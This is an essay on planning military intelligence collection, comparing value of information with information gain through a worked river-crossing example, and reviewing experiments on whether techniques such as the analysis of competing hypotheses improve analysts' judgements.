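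To use it, a staff needs hypotheses with probabilities, the actions open to the commander, the loss from each action under each hypothesis, and the error rates of the available collectors. In the river example, the probability that the neighbour is preparing an attack is 0.3, and the commander can move the reserve brigade to the river or leave it where it is. Suppose that an attack on an unreinforced river causes a loss of 100, and that a brigade in place prevents all of it. Moving the brigade causes a loss of 20, which covers fuel, fatigue and the risk to the sector it leaves. Any unit will do, as long as all the losses are measured in it.

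If the probability of attack is p, the expected loss from leaving the brigade in place is 100p, while the loss from moving it is 20 whether or not the attack comes. The commander should therefore move it whenever p is above 0.2. At 0.3, the expected loss from leaving it in place is 30, so without further information the commander should move it.

Collection can reduce that cost of 20 only if some result would lead the commander to leave the brigade where it is. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* similarly argues that how much a government will pay for a spy's facts depends on the policies it can choose from.

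### Two sensors and two measures

Suppose the staff can use only one of two collectors. Sensor A is the drone with image-recognition software, which, as before, detects 90 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 30 per cent of quiet periods. Sensor B is the signals unit that listens to the railway's dispatchers. It detects 60 per cent of real preparations but raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of quiet periods.

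One way to compare them is by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation. Uncertainty here means Shannon's entropy, which for two hypotheses is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. At p = 0.3 it is 0.88 bits. The information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

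Information gain = H(now) − [P(flag) × H(after a flag) + P(no flag) × H(after no flag)]

For the drone, this is 0.881 − (0.48 × 0.989 + 0.52 × 0.318) = 0.241 bits. The same calculation gives a slightly higher value for the signals unit, 0.259 bits.

Value of information measures how much the observation is expected to improve the outcome of the decision:

Value of information = cost of the best action now − [P(flag) × cost of the best action after a flag + P(no flag) × cost of the best action after no flag]

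If the drone raises a flag, the commander moves the brigade, at a loss of 20. If it doesn't, the probability of attack is 0.058, so the commander leaves the brigade in place, at an average loss of 5.8. The drone's value is therefore 20 − (0.48 × 20 + 0.52 × 5.8) = 7.4, compared with only 3.7 for the signals unit.

| | Drone (A) | Signals unit (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 0.48 | 0.215 |
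| Probability of attack after a flag | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Probability of attack after no flag | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Information gain | 0.241 bits | 0.259 bits |
| Value of information | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The measures disagree because the signals unit is most informative when it raises a flag, and this commander was going to move the brigade anyway. A flag that raises the probability of attack from 0.3 to 0.84 removes a lot of uncertainty but does not change the commander's decision. Only the absence of a flag does, and that absence is much more trustworthy from the drone than from the signals unit.

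Correctly leaving the brigade in place saves the commander the 20 that would have been spent on moving it. If the brigade is left in place and attacked, the extra loss is 80, which is the 100 lost in the attack minus the 20 saved. In 100 such situations, using the drone leads to 49 correct decisions to leave the brigade and 3 wrong ones, for a net saving of 740. Using the signals unit leads to 66.5 correct decisions on average and 12 wrong ones, for a net saving of 370.

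If moving the brigade becomes more expensive, the order changes, although the sensors and the neighbour are the same.

| Cost of moving the brigade | Choice without collection | Value of the drone | Value of the signals unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Move | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | Leave | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 60 | Leave | 0 | 5.1 |

If moving the brigade costs 60, the commander should move it only when the probability of attack exceeds 0.6. A flag from the drone raises that probability only to 0.56, so nothing the drone reports can change the decision. The drone's information gain is still 0.241 bits, because that calculation doesn't include costs.

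Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied information gain to experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. *Active Inference with People* (2026) likewise calls information gain a purely epistemic objective and recommends expected utility when some outcomes matter more than others.

Information gain is the value of information under one particular payoff, the logarithmic score, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains. Suppose an analyst who gave probability q to the true hypothesis loses log₂(1/q) points, which is 1 point when q is 0.5 and 3.3 points when q is 0.1. An observation's information gain is then exactly the number of points it is expected to save. A staff that ranks sensors by information gain is therefore acting as if the commander faced that payoff. According to *One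 if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), the statistician Morris DeGroot extended the idea to any kind of loss. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) calls the decision-based version "decision utility gain".

Military researchers have often preferred information gain, perhaps because using it means answering fewer difficult questions. Barr and Sherrill (1996), in *Measuring Information Gain in Tactical Operations*, used it at West Point to compare a reconnaissance helicopter with a drone in a simulated Bosnian scenario. They point out that further reconnaissance sometimes increases uncertainty. In the river example, a flag from the drone leaves the commander better informed but less certain, because it moves the probability from 0.3 to 0.56, closer to an even chance, and so raises the entropy from 0.88 to 0.99 bits. Averaged over all possible results, though, the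 gain is never negative.

Ahner (2009), in *A Normalized Weighted Entropy Measure for Sensor Allocation within Simulations*, accepts that entropy does not measure how important information is. He therefore has the commander rank the priority intelligence requirements and converts the ranks into weights. With three questions, the standard weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and the software assigns sensors to reduce the weighted total of uncertainty. The weights help when sensors could serve different questions, but they don't help to choose between the drone and the signals unit, because both address the same question and its weight multiplies both scores equally.

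### Other ways to score a question

Psychologists have proposed several more measures of how useful a question is. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, found that they gave similar rankings for the questions in several well-known experiments. But in his simulations, at least two measures gave different rankings in 7 per cent of trials with two questions and more than 99 per cent of trials with fifteen. A real collection plan often has more than fifteen options, so the choice of measure matters.

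Applying his definitions to the two sensors gives these results:

| Measure | What it averages over the possible results | Drone | Signals unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Fall in entropy | 0.241 | 0.259 |
| Probability gain | Improvement in the chance of naming the true hypothesis | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Impact | Size of the change in probability | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| Diagnosticity | How many times likelier the result is under one hypothesis than the other | 5.1 | 4.4 |

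Probability gain is much higher for the signals unit because it counts a missed attack and an unnecessary move as equally bad. Diagnosticity and the value of information both rank the drone first here, but only by coincidence, because diagnosticity would still rank it first if the loss from moving the brigade were 60 and the drone were useless.

Nelson mainly criticises diagnosticity, which earlier researchers had often treated as the correct standard. A question with any chance of ruling out a hypothesis, however small, has infinite diagnosticity. He illustrates this with about 500 passers-by on a university campus. Asking about hair length would let someone identify a passer-by's sex correctly 93 per cent of the time. Asking about a beard would do so 59 per cent of the time and asking about a skirt 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Yet the beard and skirt questions have infinite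 diagnosticity, because no woman in the sample had a beard and no man wore a skirt. The equivalent in intelligence is spending all the collection effort on trying to intercept an attack order, which would settle the matter but which the service will almost certainly never get.

People seem to avoid this mistake in simple cases. Nelson asked 151 students to rank four questions about imaginary creatures and analysed 148 responses. Of these, 32 per cent exactly matched the ranking by information gain, 27 per cent matched the ranking by probability gain, and none matched the ranking by diagnosticity. If the students had ranked at random, about six of the 148 would have matched any given order. Nelson's paper says nine because it miscounts the possible orders. Unlike a collection manager, the students were given all the probabilities.

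Baron, Beattie and Hershey found a different weakness in experiments that Nelson reanalyses. People rated some medical tests as useful even though no result could improve the choice of treatment, which the experimenters called information bias. Nelson replies that most of these tests would reduce uncertainty, so the ratings look sensible if the aim is knowledge. A commander with one brigade and a deadline would still waste a flight by collecting information that could not improve the decision.

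Analysts have their own method for choosing indicators, a structured analytic technique called the Indicators Validator. They list several scenarios and rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each one, on a verbal scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. An indicator scores well if it is likely in the scenario it is meant to reveal and unlikely in the others. A chapter in the final report of SAS-114, a NATO research group on uncertainty in intelligence, compares the technique with information gain.

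The technique's main weakness is that it ignores how probable the scenarios are. Suppose the neighbour may be preparing an attack (probability 0.30), running an exercise (0.65) or staging a bluff (0.05). Stockpiles of blood at the front are highly likely in an attack or a bluff but highly unlikely in an exercise. Cancelled leave is highly likely in an attack or an exercise but highly unlikely in a bluff. Each indicator separates attack from only one alternative, so both indicators get the same score.

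If "highly likely" means 0.9 and "highly unlikely" means 0.1, the information gain is 0.49 bits for the blood and 0.12 bits for the cancelled leave. The blood is four times as informative because it distinguishes an attack from the most likely explanation. The technique also scores only an indicator's appearance, although its absence may be what changes the decision, as with the drone. It still helps analysts discard indicators that are equally likely in every scenario, and it makes them consider alternatives. A staff could fix much of the problem by writing a rough probability beside each scenario before comparing scores.

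### Cost, delay and a second sensor

The staff should also subtract the burden of collection from its value. If that burden is 5 on the commander's scale for a drone flight and 1 for the signals unit, their net values are 2.4 and 2.7, and the signals unit becomes the better choice. *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) applies the same rule to human observers, who should be asked for a report only if its value exceeds the burden of getting it, including the effort of switching attention.

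The largest drawback of using a sensor is often that it can't do other work at the same time. If the same flight would be worth 6 to a neighbouring commander, sending it to the rail yard gives up at least 6. Other drawbacks, such as the danger that a question will expose a human source, are harder to express in the same units. The method in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021), tried on a maritime case, identifies which new arguments would change a conclusion and leaves analysts to weigh them against the costs and risks of collecting the evidence.

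Delay reduces a report's value in two ways. The report may miss the deadline, and the commander then has to act without it. If the drone's report has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, its value falls from 7.4 to 5.9. The situation may also change after the drone has taken its images. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour who was not preparing an attack starts preparing one before the decision. The probability of attack when nothing is flagged is then 0.15 instead of 0.06, and the drone's value falls to 2.5. If that chance rises to just over 15 per cent, the flight is worthless, because the commander should move the brigade whatever the images show.

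Information about moving targets loses value in a fairly regular way. The area a vehicle could have reached grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so each doubling of the time quadruples the area and adds two bits of uncertainty. Barr and Sherrill suggest that the curve generally has this shape whatever the target's speed. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a dissertation from Stanford's decision analysis programme, studies this kind of loss and how information can regain value.

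Suppose the staff can use both sensors, and that their errors are independent. Together the sensors are worth 8.35, much less than the sum of their separate values, 7.4 for the drone and 3.7 for the signals unit. If the drone is already flying, the signals unit adds only 0.95. It would add even less if both sensors tended to miss the same attacks, and nothing if it repeated the drone's report. Shared false alarms, however, would make the signals unit more useful to this commander. If it raised false alarms only when the drone had already raised one, it would never prompt an unnecessary move after a quiet result from the drone, and it would add 1.44.

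A staff can save money by waiting for one result before ordering the next. If the drone raises a flag, the signals unit has no value, because the probability of attack would be 0.35 even if the signals unit raised no flag, and the brigade should still move. If the drone raises no flag, the signals unit is worth 1.8, since it might detect an attack that the drone missed. This commander should therefore send the second sensor when the drone raises no flag, although the natural impulse is to send it to confirm an alarm.

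If using each sensor subtracts 1 from the value of collection, the drone alone has a net value of 6.4. Using both sensors at once gives 6.35, so adding the signals unit slightly lowers the net value. Using the drone first, and the signals unit only if the drone raises no flag, gives 6.8. This plan requires enough time to use one sensor after the other, and a staff close to its deadline may have to either use both at once or do without one.

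Scoring sensors one at a time can also miss useful combinations. If moving the brigade means a loss of 60, the drone has no value alone but adds 0.75 to the value of the signals unit, because flags from both are more convincing than a flag from either one. Nelson cites work showing that people who look only one question ahead may need more questions on average than people who plan the whole sequence. Planning the sequence requires knowing how the sources' errors depend on one another, and a staff rarely knows this.

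### When the adversary hides or the commander disagrees

The calculations so far assume that the neighbour does nothing about the drone. If the neighbour camouflages its bridging trucks and the drone's recall falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the value of the flight falls from 7.4 to 0.2. If recall falls to 0.5 and the staff doesn't know, the flight is worse than no flight. It leads the commander to leave the brigade in place too often, which raises the average cost from 20 to 22.2.

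If the neighbour parks decoy trucks in the yard during quiet periods and the false-positive rate rises to 0.8, the drone's value falls to 0.4. The commander is still no worse off than without the drone, because the false alarms only prompt a move the commander would have made anyway. Decoys could do more harm if moving the brigade were expensive and the default were to leave it. A staff worried about deception should therefore ask which result would change the commander's decision and how the adversary could fake it.

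A planner can consider a range of possible error rates and choose the sensor that does best in the worst case. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) treats surveillance as a series of such decisions and narrows the range of credible models as observations come in. Any such method is weak against an adversary who behaves normally while the planner is learning and changes later.

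Collection managers don't make the final decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) addresses cases where an experimenter chooses what to observe and someone else, whose decision rule may be uncertain, acts on the results. It recommends judging each possible set of observations by the outcome the experimenter expects given how the decision maker will actually choose, rather than how the experimenter would choose.

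In the river example, suppose the staff's costs are right but the commander is cautious and will leave the brigade only if the probability of attack is below 0.05. The drone's best result lowers it to 0.058 and the signals unit's to 0.15, so neither sensor alone is worth anything to this commander. Together they can lower it to 0.025, and the pair is worth the full 8.35. A staff that expected the commander to follow the calculation would send only the drone and achieve nothing. It would be better to ask beforehand what the commander would do after each possible report.

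### When to stop collecting

A simple stopping rule is to keep collecting until no remaining observation is worth the resources it would take. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this rule for AI assistants that must decide whether to ask another question or act. In the river example, if neither the drone nor the signals unit has flagged anything, a third independent sensor as good as the signals unit would be worth about 0.2, so the staff should stop unless using it would take almost no resources. Staff who follow this rule can stop too early when two observations are useful only together, so they should also check the obvious pairs.

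Stopping this way leaves some uncertainty, which can be uncomfortable. But even perfect knowledge would be worth only 14 in this example, because the commander would still have to pay 20 in the 30 per cent of cases where an attack was coming. Similarly, in a simulated-combat experiment by Barr and Sherrill, a tactical commander needed only a moderate amount of information to accomplish the mission, though additional information reduced the cost of success. They call the experiment modest and suggest that the finding may apply more widely.

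Software may also continue collecting for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that AI agents could correctly judge new evidence to be useless but rarely stopped because of it. When the program running the agents enforced a stopping rule based on the agents' own judgements, average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for five models. Given twice the budget, some of the smaller models made 61 to 71 per cent more queries for no gain. An intelligence service that lets agents search its databases should therefore enforce the stopping rule from outside the agent.

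### Objections to treating collection as a calculation

Nobody knows that the probability of attack is 0.3. Analysts estimate such numbers from a few loosely similar cases, and putting a guess into a formula can make it look like a measurement. But a rough estimate is often enough to choose a sensor. In this example, the drone is worth more than the signals unit at any prior between 0.17 and 0.64, so analysts who disagree about whether the chance of attack is 25 or 40 per cent can still agree to fly it.

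Intelligence services already state probabilities. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the two scales that British analysts use, the Probability Yardstick and a separate rating of analytical confidence. A staff can run the calculation with the lowest and highest probabilities that a verbal term covers, and if the preferred sensor changes, the choice depends on the estimate.

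The sensors' error rates may be harder to estimate than the prior, because nobody can stage repeated invasions to measure how often bridging trucks precede one. Analysts have to judge how often that happens, and the calculation is only as good as their judgement. Any informal argument for sending the drone depends on the same judgement, although it is easier to overlook there.

A more serious problem is that the true explanation may not be on the list. The neighbour might be moving bridging equipment to evacuate its own people from a flood. If no analyst has thought of that, they will not assign it a probability or consider which sensors could reveal it. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) accepts that someone who knows their model is incomplete should not let its predictions fully determine which outcomes count. It replaces the model's probabilities with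 a more flexible set of weights when comparing experiments.

That helps when a model is somewhat wrong, but it gives a staff no reason to look for floods. As a precaution, the staff can give some probability to "something else" and reserve some collection for broad coverage. It should also revisit its list of hypotheses when results are unlikely under all of them. The staff has to judge how large the reserve should be, with little help from the mathematics.

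Some commanders won't discuss numbers, perhaps because they doubt the analysts' figures or dislike assigning a value to casualties. The staff can still get most of what it needs by asking what the commander would do if the yard were empty and if it were full of trucks. If the answers are the same, the flight has no value for that decision. Ahner chose to require only a ranking in his method, partly to avoid burdening a busy commander. But a commander who would leave the brigade in place at a 10 per cent risk and move it at 30 per cent already has a threshold somewhere between the two, and refusing to state it makes it harder for the staff to collect the right information.

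The objection best supported by military experience is that much useful collection serves no particular decision. *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007) describes the experience of Colonel Gregory Fontenot, who took a US brigade to north-east Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. Fontenot began with priority intelligence requirements tied to decisions he expected to make, as doctrine required. He abandoned them within weeks. He found it extremely difficult to foresee the decisions, did not know when answers would arrive, and had questions that technical sensors could not answer. He began to ask about demographics, economics and culture, and about whether his brigade was having any effect.

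Spinuzzi concludes that a commander's information requirements should help the commander understand the situation, make planned decisions and assess progress. He thinks the balance depends on the kind of operation, since planned decisions dominate in conventional war, while in counter-insurgency commanders mostly adjust to events they did not foresee. His evidence about Bosnia is one commander's recollection more than ten years later, so it does not show that the new questions led to better results. But it describes a real problem for any method that starts from a named decision.

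Fontenot told Spinuzzi, however, that he made important decisions "every day" in Bosnia, whereas conventional operations offer few. He could not list these decisions in advance. Knowledge of local politics can be valuable because it improves many small decisions that nobody can yet name. Information gain is a reasonable substitute for value of information in this kind of collection, since Lindley designed it for learning without a decision in view. A staff could reserve some of its effort for general understanding and use information gain to choose what to collect within that share. It should use value of information for the brigade, where the actions and the deadline are known.

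### What software can calculate and what people must supply

Once a staff has the inputs, a spreadsheet can update the probabilities, calculate both measures and compare every order in which to use a handful of sensors. With dozens of sensors and questions, there are too many possible plans to check them all, so specialised programs search for good ones instead.

Software can also propose questions. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues use a language model to generate candidate questions, and a program chooses the one with the highest expected information gain, calculated from the model's probabilities. This method did substantially better than asking the model directly in games such as Twenty Questions. Twenty Questions has a fixed answer and an honest opponent, and each question uses one turn. In intelligence work, the model's probabilities would need checking against outside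 evidence before anyone used them to direct a drone.

Language models are worse at identifying which decisions a situation will require than at stating the limits on what a force may do. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the documents for ten invented military crises and asked for the analysis a staff prepares before planning. An AI judge, whose grading the researchers had compared with that of four trained planners, checked the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of them. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 72 per cent for stating the limits on the force, but 38 per cent for decision points and the places to watch, and 31 per cent for the commander's critical information requirements.

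About 60 per cent of the failures were outright omissions. These are hard to catch in collection planning, because a program can't calculate the value of answering a question that isn't on its list. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human planners to write their own analyses, so the results do not show that people would do better, but they suggest that a staff should write its own list of decisions before reading the model's.

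Researchers have also paid more attention to collecting material than to using it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work on publicly available sources, counts 14 main papers on collection and 12 on analysis, but only four each on decision support and human review.

People therefore still have to specify the decision, the available actions and the deadline, and to check whether the list of hypotheses leaves out anything plausible. They also have to decide how bad each outcome would be. Whether losing the river line is five times as bad as weakening another sector is a judgement about lives and political aims, and the commander is responsible for it. A model could produce a figure, but better data would not make it correct. People can, however, improve their estimates of error rates with trials, records of past collection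 and advice from specialists who use each sensor.

Software can then show which of these inputs most needs attention by varying each one in turn until the recommendation changes. In the river example, the drone remains the better choice over a wide range of priors, but not if its recall is below about 0.75. So the staff would learn more by spending an hour asking how often the neighbour could prepare an attack without visible trucks than by spending it arguing about whether the chance of attack is 0.3 or 0.4.

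## Which training methods improve analysts' judgement

The choice between the drone and the signals unit depends on analysts' estimates and on their list of possible explanations. Intelligence agencies try to improve these judgements by teaching analysts about common mental errors and by giving them set procedures to follow. They adopted most of this training because it seemed sensible, long before anyone tested it carefully.

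Much of this training goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who applied psychologists' experiments to intelligence work in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The experiments revealed cognitive biases, systematic errors in how people weigh evidence, judge causes and estimate probabilities. Agencies worry most about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. It is a popular explanation for the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* argues that, on complex issues, managing such biases matters at least as much as knowing the subject.

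Heuer is more cautious in his chapter on the experiments, from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He explains that a bias will appear in any group of people but won't distort all of each person's judgements. An analyst who has learned about confirmation bias therefore still doesn't know which of their judgements it has affected, or by how much.

Exercises that make people do something specific look more promising. The National Research Council cites two experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that the outcome was obvious. In both, people who knew the outcome showed less of this bias if they had to explain how things could have turned out differently.

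Structured analytic techniques apply the same idea to whole assessments. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, write that Heuer and his colleague Jack Davis introduced them as optional aids. After the attacks of September 2001 and the error over Iraq, a 2004 US law made them compulsory, and Britain and other allies made similar reforms. The number of techniques has since grown quickly, but agencies have done little to find out whether they work.

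### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* presents it as an eight-step procedure and calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In the river example, an analyst would first list the possible explanations: an attack, an exercise or a bluff. The analyst would then list the evidence, such as reports of bridging trucks near the river, stocks of blood at the front and cancelled leave.

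The analyst then draws a matrix and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst works row by row, testing each item against every hypothesis before moving to the next, to avoid simply building a case for a favourite.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging trucks near the river | 1 | 1 | 1 |
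| Stocks of blood at the front | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Cancelled leave | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't separate the hypotheses, here the trucks. In the fifth, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely, which here is attack. The analyst then checks how far this ranking depends on a few items. If the report about the blood were false, attack and exercise would tie at zero, so that report is worth rechecking. The last two steps are to report the conclusion, including the alternatives, and to list future observations that might change it.

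Adding up only the negative ratings is the oddest part. Mandel and colleagues suspect that it comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper meant universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but a single report can rarely refute a claim about what one government is doing this month.

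The rule also discards information. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four of five items of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. ACH ranks B higher. In the river example, ACH excludes the trucks from the matrix because they fit all three hypotheses, although they were three times as likely if an attack was being prepared as if it was not.

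Nor does the matrix have a place for base rates. With the figures from the earlier comparison of indicators, and assuming that the blood and the cancelled leave are independent evidence, the probabilities become:

Attack: 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, or 79 per cent of the total

Exercise: 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0585, or 19 per cent

Bluff: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0045, or 1.5 per cent

ACH gets the most likely explanation right but has exercise and bluff tied, when an exercise is 13 times as likely as a bluff.

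Analysts can also agree about the evidence and still get different rankings. Mandel and colleagues imagine five items that count mildly against A and three that count more strongly against B. A's total is −5. An analyst who readily uses −2 gives B a total of −6 and ranks A first, while one who saves −2 for extreme cases gives B −3 and ranks B first. (Their paper has these two rankings the wrong way round, but the point stands.)

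### What fifty British analysts did with it

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts who were taking a course at a British intelligence organisation. On average, the analysts were about 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training before the test and had to use ACH in it. The others had the training afterwards and could work however they liked.

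The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

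Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written working of the same 50 people. The two papers report different aspects of one experiment, so they do not independently confirm each other.

| Measure | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how well items separate the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
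| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be assessed |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

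The first two rows favour ACH, and a supervisor who read the papers would probably have preferred the trained group's work, but its answers were no more accurate. The five-point difference in average error could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. The interval does rule out a large benefit from ACH on this task.

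An analyst who used all 12 facts and did the arithmetic perfectly, but left out the base rates (the sizes of the tribes), would have chosen the Acanda, the least likely answer. Nearly all of the ACH group left them out. The procedure they were taught had no step for base rates, but about half of the untrained analysts thought of using them unprompted.

Neither group did well. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25 per cent for each tribe would have had an average error of about 13 points, and someone who used only the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of about 10. Most of the analysts' extra error came from giving probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. When they were asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to about 100 per cent.

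Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen also counted the evidence for it, which is arguably better reasoning. The experiment therefore tested the organisation's half-day course, which is useful because an agency needs to know whether its course works, but it arguably hardly tested ACH itself. Official guidance contains similar departures. Dhami and colleagues note that the British defence intelligence handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and then to add up the scores. Analysts are right to score these likelihoods, but under Bayes' rule they should multiply them instead of adding them.

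One result in ACH's favour bears directly on collection. The analysts also rated how useful each of the 12 facts was for identifying the tribe, and Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with probability gain, one of the measures used earlier to compare the drone with the signals unit. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group, a very large difference (1.59 standard deviations). But analysts in the ACH group who rated the facts well by this measure were no more accurate about the tribe, perhaps because the scoring rule gave them no good way to use their sense of which facts mattered. Filling in a matrix may therefore help analysts choose what to look for more than it helps them judge which hypothesis is true. Nobody has repeated this comparison on a real collection problem.

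### Other tests and the case for ACH

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). They measured whether people's confidence in their first hypothesis affected how they interpreted later evidence. ACH reduced this effect only among participants with no professional experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with. The study had 24 participants, too few to settle the question for either group.

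A later British experiment tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The technique did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which participants read the evidence. The possibility that a source was lying had the most effect on how far participants believed its report. The research as a whole, only six experiments at the latest count, suggests that ACH does little or nothing to improve judgements and may make them worse.

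Some of the studies in this literature are weak in ways that could hide either a benefit or a harm. Dhami and colleagues describe one study of 27 junior engineers and another of nine three-person groups of students. All nine groups used analysis of competing hypotheses, so the study couldn't show whether they would have done worse without it. It did find stronger confirmation bias in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. A manager could act on that finding without any technique, by choosing people who disagree.

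In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 techniques in 2017 and judged the evidence for ACH highly credible. Mandel and colleagues think that conclusion is unwarranted, given the small samples, missing control groups and mixed results. In its handbook, the US government calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence.

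A better defence is that the tribe puzzle leaves out what ACH is for, since real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses and a table of probabilities. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a murkier one. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence, which they tested, but less so about thinking of explanations, because the puzzle supplied all four tribes. If ACH prompts an analyst to write "flood evacuation" beside "attack" and "exercise", it could be valuable even with a poor scoring rule, and this experiment could not have detected that benefit.

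Heuer also recommended ACH for controversial questions because it leaves an audit trail. A reviewer can see which reports an analyst considered and dispute a particular rating. But nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their final matrix, so their audit trail would have misled the reviewer. An agency that wants a record of the reasoning should ask analysts to explain any mismatch.

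### One agency's course and its sixth version

The final report of the NATO group on uncertainty in intelligence describes how one agency developed six successive versions of its analysis course. The report also includes a survey of 144 analysts, in which only 16 per cent put the stages of their work in the recommended order. Neither experience nor training was related to the order they gave.

That could mean that analysts didn't retain the training, or that the recommended order describes the work badly. Collection staffs don't work in strict sequence either, and an analyst who redefines a problem after reading the evidence isn't necessarily being careless. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of analysts who follow the order with that of analysts who don't.

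Dhami and Careless (2021), in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*, also start from the problem that analysts do not routinely follow a logical sequence. Their guide is meant to support analysts through the work. Content validation checks whether such a guide covers what it should. This is a sensible stage in designing a course, and most structured techniques have had less validation. However, a guide can cover everything an analyst ought to do without making judgements more accurate.

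### Teaching analysts to count cases

Training can directly address the gap in skill that the tribe puzzle exposed. In an experiment published in 2015, Mandel taught 43 intelligence analysts to set out probability problems as trees of cases. These trees use branches to show the counting method used at the start to work out what a flag on the rail yard means.

The analysts solved comparable problems before and immediately after the instruction. Afterwards their answers were closer to those given by Bayes' rule, which are correct for problems like these, so the analysts had become more accurate. Their answers were also more consistent. The probabilities they gave to a hypothesis and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100 per cent, and they were more likely to choose the category they had rated as more probable.

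The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing similar problems twice. It also tested people straight after the lesson, so it can't show whether the skill lasts. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer provided some evidence in 2001 on whether such skills last, though not with analysts. They compared people who learned to represent problems as counts of cases with people who learned to put probabilities into the formula. Those who learned to use counts improved more at first, and their gains held up better in later tests.

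Someone who can solve a tree problem still has to notice when a real question has the same structure and find plausible numbers for it. A later experiment, with people standing in for analysts, compared ACH with a method that led them through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people allow for relationships between items of evidence. Teaching people why the counts work may matter more than giving them a form to fill in, but no study has compared the two approaches among working analysts.

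### Games and practice at forecasting

Training can also target biases directly if it makes people practise. Dhami and colleagues point to experiments by Carey Morewedge and others, published in 2015, in which some participants played a video game that put them in situations likely to trigger a bias. The game measured each player's bias, explained it with examples, and gave them more practice with personal feedback. Other participants watched an instructional video.

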